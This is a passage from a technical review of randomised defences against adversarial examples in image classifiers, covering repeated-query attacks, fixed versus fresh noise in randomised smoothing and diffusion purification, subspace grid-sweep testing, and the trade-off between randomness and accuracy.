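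### What repeated attempts do

Everything so far assumes that the attacker gets one attempt. Lucas and colleagues consider an attacker who submits the same image repeatedly and needs only one mistake. If the classifier is right on a share $p$ of draws, it is right $N$ times in a row with probability $p^N$. For $p = 0.99$ and 100 attempts, that is 0.37. A deterministic classifier gives the same answer every time, so resubmitting the image doesn't help the attacker.

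A mixture of two networks also loses its advantage when the attacker can make enough attempts. The attacker then succeeds on every image that can fool either network, a share of $b+c+d+e$, so the mixture is at least as easy to fool as the worse network alone.

However, fixing the noise doesn't protect every image. If the classifier labels an image correctly on 99% of draws, one fixed seed in a hundred will mislabel it every time. Lucas and colleagues present their inequality as true for each image, but it holds only on average over images and seeds. Fixing the seed still stops an attacker from turning occasional mistakes into near-certain ones.

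They tested this on randomised smoothing, using 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image. They divided the predictions into groups of $n$, took the most common class in each group as one answer, and calculated how often at least one of many answers would be wrong. The randomised version became less accurate with every extra attempt, even at $n = 100$, while the fixed-noise version's accuracy stayed the same.

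Voting over many draws weakens the argument. Suppose the correct class wins 70% of single draws and there is only one other class. A single draw is wrong 30% of the time, but a vote of 101 draws is wrong only about once in 77,000 times, so an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 0.1% chance of succeeding. If the correct class wins only 55% of draws, the same vote is wrong 16% of the time, and ten attempts give an 82% chance of success. An attacker will therefore look for images on which the vote is close. As the number of draws grows, such images become rarer, and the classifier loses almost all of its unpredictability and becomes the fixed function that Hill and colleagues say evaluators should be testing.

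The argument also depends on the application. Someone uploading a banned picture may need only one success and may face no penalty for failed uploads. But if the system blocks an account after three rejected images, an attack with a 1% success rate per attempt succeeds only about 3% of the time. Lucas and colleagues say they have in mind cases where queries are easy to make and carry little risk.

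A defender might compute the noise seed from the image and a secret key, so that resubmitting the same image always gives the same noise. But an attacker could then get new noise by changing one pixel by a single brightness step.

### What does fixing the noise cost?

If unpredictability protected these classifiers, removing it should make them much easier to fool. Lucas and colleagues used PGD to attack three defences, each with a fixed random seed and with fresh noise. For smoothing, both versions had the same robust accuracy once each prediction used about five noisy copies of the input. For a defence based on an energy-based model, the two versions had almost identical robust accuracy throughout. DiffPure, however, had 67% robust accuracy with one seed, 83% when it alternated between two, and 88% with fresh noise.

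They conclude that robustness comes mostly from deterministic parts of these defences, such as voting and denoising. This is plausible for smoothing, because a vote over several copies changes the classifier whether or not the noise is new. The DiffPure result is much weaker evidence. It comes from a single PGD-type attack, the version in AutoAttack, which barely affected the original DiffPure, since 88% is close to its accuracy on unaltered images. Lee and Kim later reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 46.84% with better gradients. The result therefore can't show how much protection the fresh noise provides, and a stronger attack might also have greatly reduced the 67%.

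Lucas and colleagues acknowledge another drawback of a fixed seed, which is that smoothing loses its certificate if the attacker knows the seed. The certificate requires the noise to be independent of the image, but an attacker who knows the 100 noise patterns can design an image to suit them. The classifier is then, in effect, a vote among 100 known networks, and the theorem gives no bound on the distance to their joint boundary. Lucas and colleagues' attacks did no better with this knowledge, but they don't claim that no attack could benefit from it.

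### Does purification depend on unpredictable noise?

In two later papers, the attacker had all of the random numbers, and the effect was much larger. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* tested a purifier similar to DiffPure on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. This purifier adds noise to the image once at the start and a little more at each denoising step.

| What the attacker knows about the noise | Robust accuracy |
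|---|---|
| Nothing in advance (gradients averaged over ten draws) | 47.27% |
| The initial noise | 45.41% |
| The noise in the denoising steps | 35.25% |
| All of it | 16.80% |

This may explain the smaller drop that Lucas and colleagues saw. They describe the initial noise as DiffPure's only random component, although its denoising steps normally add noise too. If their fixed seed controlled only the initial noise, most of the unpredictability remained. The weak attack could also explain the difference.

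*Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, a 2025 paper since revised, reports similar results. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 59.3% when the attack averaged gradients over fresh draws of the noise and 23.7% when the noise was fixed and known. On ImageNet, at a budget of 4/255, the figures were 59.0% and 29.5%, though these attacks used BPDA's approximate gradients.

There are two possible reasons why an attacker who knows the noise does far better. There may be no single perturbation that fools most draws, as with the coin toss between A and B, in which case the noise does protect against a single attempt. Or such perturbations may exist, and the attacks failed to find them. The second paper attributes the gap to gradient masking, another name for obfuscated gradients. It found that perturbations designed for two different seeds had a correlation of only 0.08. Averaging the gradients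 raised the correlation with the best fixed-seed attack to only 0.17.

Low correlation fits either explanation, because a perturbation that works on most draws need not resemble the best one for any particular draw. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* argues that the protection is real. In its main experiment, the attacker knew 128 sets of noise and attacked them all at once. The average direction raised the loss much less than a direction designed for one set. But this attack took only one gradient step, so it can't rule out a perturbation that works on most of the 128 sets. In the same paper, a longer attack with 200 steps and 20 draws per step reduced the purifier's accuracy from 47.27% to 41.02%, although the attacker didn't know the noise, so at least part of the apparent protection came from weak attacks.

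Some robustness remains even when the attacker knows everything, and repeated attempts can't reduce it. With the noise fixed, purification brings slightly different versions of an image closer together. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* found that a cloud of perturbed images with a radius of 1.00 shrank to 0.24 under fixed noise but grew to 3.28 with fresh noise. It also found that purifiers that shrink such differences more are more robust under fixed noise. Three purifiers that shrank random perturbations to 28%, 23% and 20% of their size kept 10.9%, 23.7% and 34.9% accuracy respectively.

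Some designers try to increase the randomness instead. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* added an extra random stage to make the attack's gradients noisier, which improved robust accuracy but slightly lowered clean accuracy. *Random Sampling for Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification* (2024) reports over 80% robust accuracy for a purifier built around random sampling. That figure comes from the paper's own tests, and similar figures for earlier purifiers have fallen under stronger attacks.

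### Searching a small subspace exhaustively

Lucas and colleagues also recommend fixed noise because it makes a defence easier to test. They introduce *subspace grid-sweep*, which looks for adversarial examples without gradients. A CIFAR-10 image has too many dimensions to search completely, so the method works in a slice of one to six dimensions:

1. Choose one to six perpendicular directions in the space of images.
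2. Place an evenly spaced grid over the part of this slice within the budget, and classify every point on it.
3. Try the same number of random points in the slice.
4. Run PGD in the same slice, with up to 20 restarts, and compare which images each method fools.

If the grid finds adversarial examples that PGD misses, the gradients are probably misleading. Lucas and colleagues made this comparison at an $L_2$ budget of 0.5 on an ordinary network and a $k$-winners-take-all network. The table gives the share of vulnerable images that each method found. An image counts as vulnerable if any method fooled the network on it.

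| Network | Grid | Random points | PGD, 1 start | PGD, 10 starts | PGD, 20 starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98% | 99% | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| $k$-winners-take-all | 95% | 88% | 63% | 86% | 91% |

PGD with ten starts found every vulnerable image on the ordinary network, but on the other network it still missed some after 20 starts. In six dimensions, it found only 83% of the vulnerable images on that network, while the grid found them all. Like the earlier attack by Tramèr and colleagues, this shows that the defence makes adversarial examples harder to find but does not remove them.

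The method can expose bad gradients, but it can't measure robustness. If the boundary is flat, the nearest adversarial example in a random six-dimensional slice is about 23 times as far away as the nearest one overall, so a search up to a distance of 0.5 would find adversarial examples only for images within about 0.02 of the boundary.

Fixing the noise makes this search much easier because each grid point needs only one prediction. In six dimensions, the grid has up to 531,441 points. That many predictions is feasible, but a randomised classifier that needs 150 draws per point for a reliable answer would take up to about 80 million predictions per image. $k$-winners-take-all is already deterministic, so this experiment demonstrates the tool but doesn't show that any weakness had been missed because of randomness.

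### Long standard attacks and trained indifference

Many published defences may not have been random enough to make a classifier harder to fool. Gao and colleagues repeated earlier attacks on five defences but computed only one gradient at each step, usually taking more or smaller steps to compensate.

| Defence | Gradients with averaging | Success | Gradients without averaging | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
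| Random image transformations | 30,000 | 100% | 1,000 | 99.0% |
| Random resizing and placement | 30,000 | 100% | 200 | 100% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | 5,000 | 100% | 500 | 100% |
| $k$-winners-take-all | 100,000 | 100% | 40,000 | 98.4% |
| *The Odds are Odd* | 4,000 | 100% | 4,000 | 96.1% |

An attack with many small steps averages over random draws. In the Adv-BNN example, a pixel attacked with one draw per step reaches only about two-thirds of the allowed change on average. With steps a tenth as large, it reaches about 96%, but this takes around 150 steps.

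Averaging gradients over several random draws at each step becomes useful to an attacker when the defence is more random. Against smoothing with $\sigma = 0.5$ on ImageNet, an attack that took 1,000 steps with one gradient each reached its chosen class on 34.8% of images. With the same number of gradients split into 100 steps of ten draws each, the attack succeeded on 40.3%.

More randomness creates another difficulty, because the network has to be trained to give the right answer despite it. Gao and colleagues argue that the better the network learns to do this, the less protection the randomness gives. In the extreme case, the random transformation no longer affects the network's answer, so an attacker can ignore it.

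They prove the trade-off in a simple model. Each "image" is a single number drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation 1, centred at $+1$ for one class and $-1$ for the other. The best classifier checks the number's sign. The defence adds noise with a mean of 1. The table shows the results of their formulas for noise with a standard deviation of 1 and an attacker who can shift each number by 0.5.

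| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Correct answers that survive the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |
| Noise, classifier unchanged | 71.1% | 60.9% | 85.7% |
| Noise, classifier retrained | 76.0% | 63.8% | 83.9% |
| Noise, retrained, vote over many draws | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |

Gao and colleagues measure robustness by the last column, which rises when noise is added and falls back as training and voting restore accuracy. But accuracy under attack is lower with unpredictable noise than without it. The noise itself causes so many mistakes that the attacker has fewer correct answers left to overturn. A paper that reports only attack success rates on correctly classified images can therefore show an improvement even when accuracy under attack has fallen.

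Voting does not help in this model because the boundary is a single point, and averaging over the noise does not move it. Averaging can move the boundaries of real networks, which are curved and lie in thousands of dimensions. Randomised smoothing gets its guarantee from that average, so the trade-off is not an argument against using smoothing for certification.

Gao and colleagues found the same pattern on Imagenette. They applied up to six of the transformations from the Barrage of Random Transforms, first to an ordinary network and then to one trained on transformed images. This training raised clean accuracy above 90% and the attack's success rate to nearly 100%. With Gaussian noise at $\sigma = 0.3$ or more, attacks aimed at a particular wrong class almost never worked on the ordinary network but succeeded far more often after training. But the ordinary network is of little practical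 use because it misclassifies many noisy images even without an attack.

Gao and colleagues suggest using randomness to choose between different ways of solving the task, such as using separate parts of an image or different kinds of sensor data. Each would have to be accurate alone, and an attack on one would have to fail on the others. A mixture that meets these conditions has a large $d$ and beats its best member, without requiring the network to make mistakes on unaltered images.
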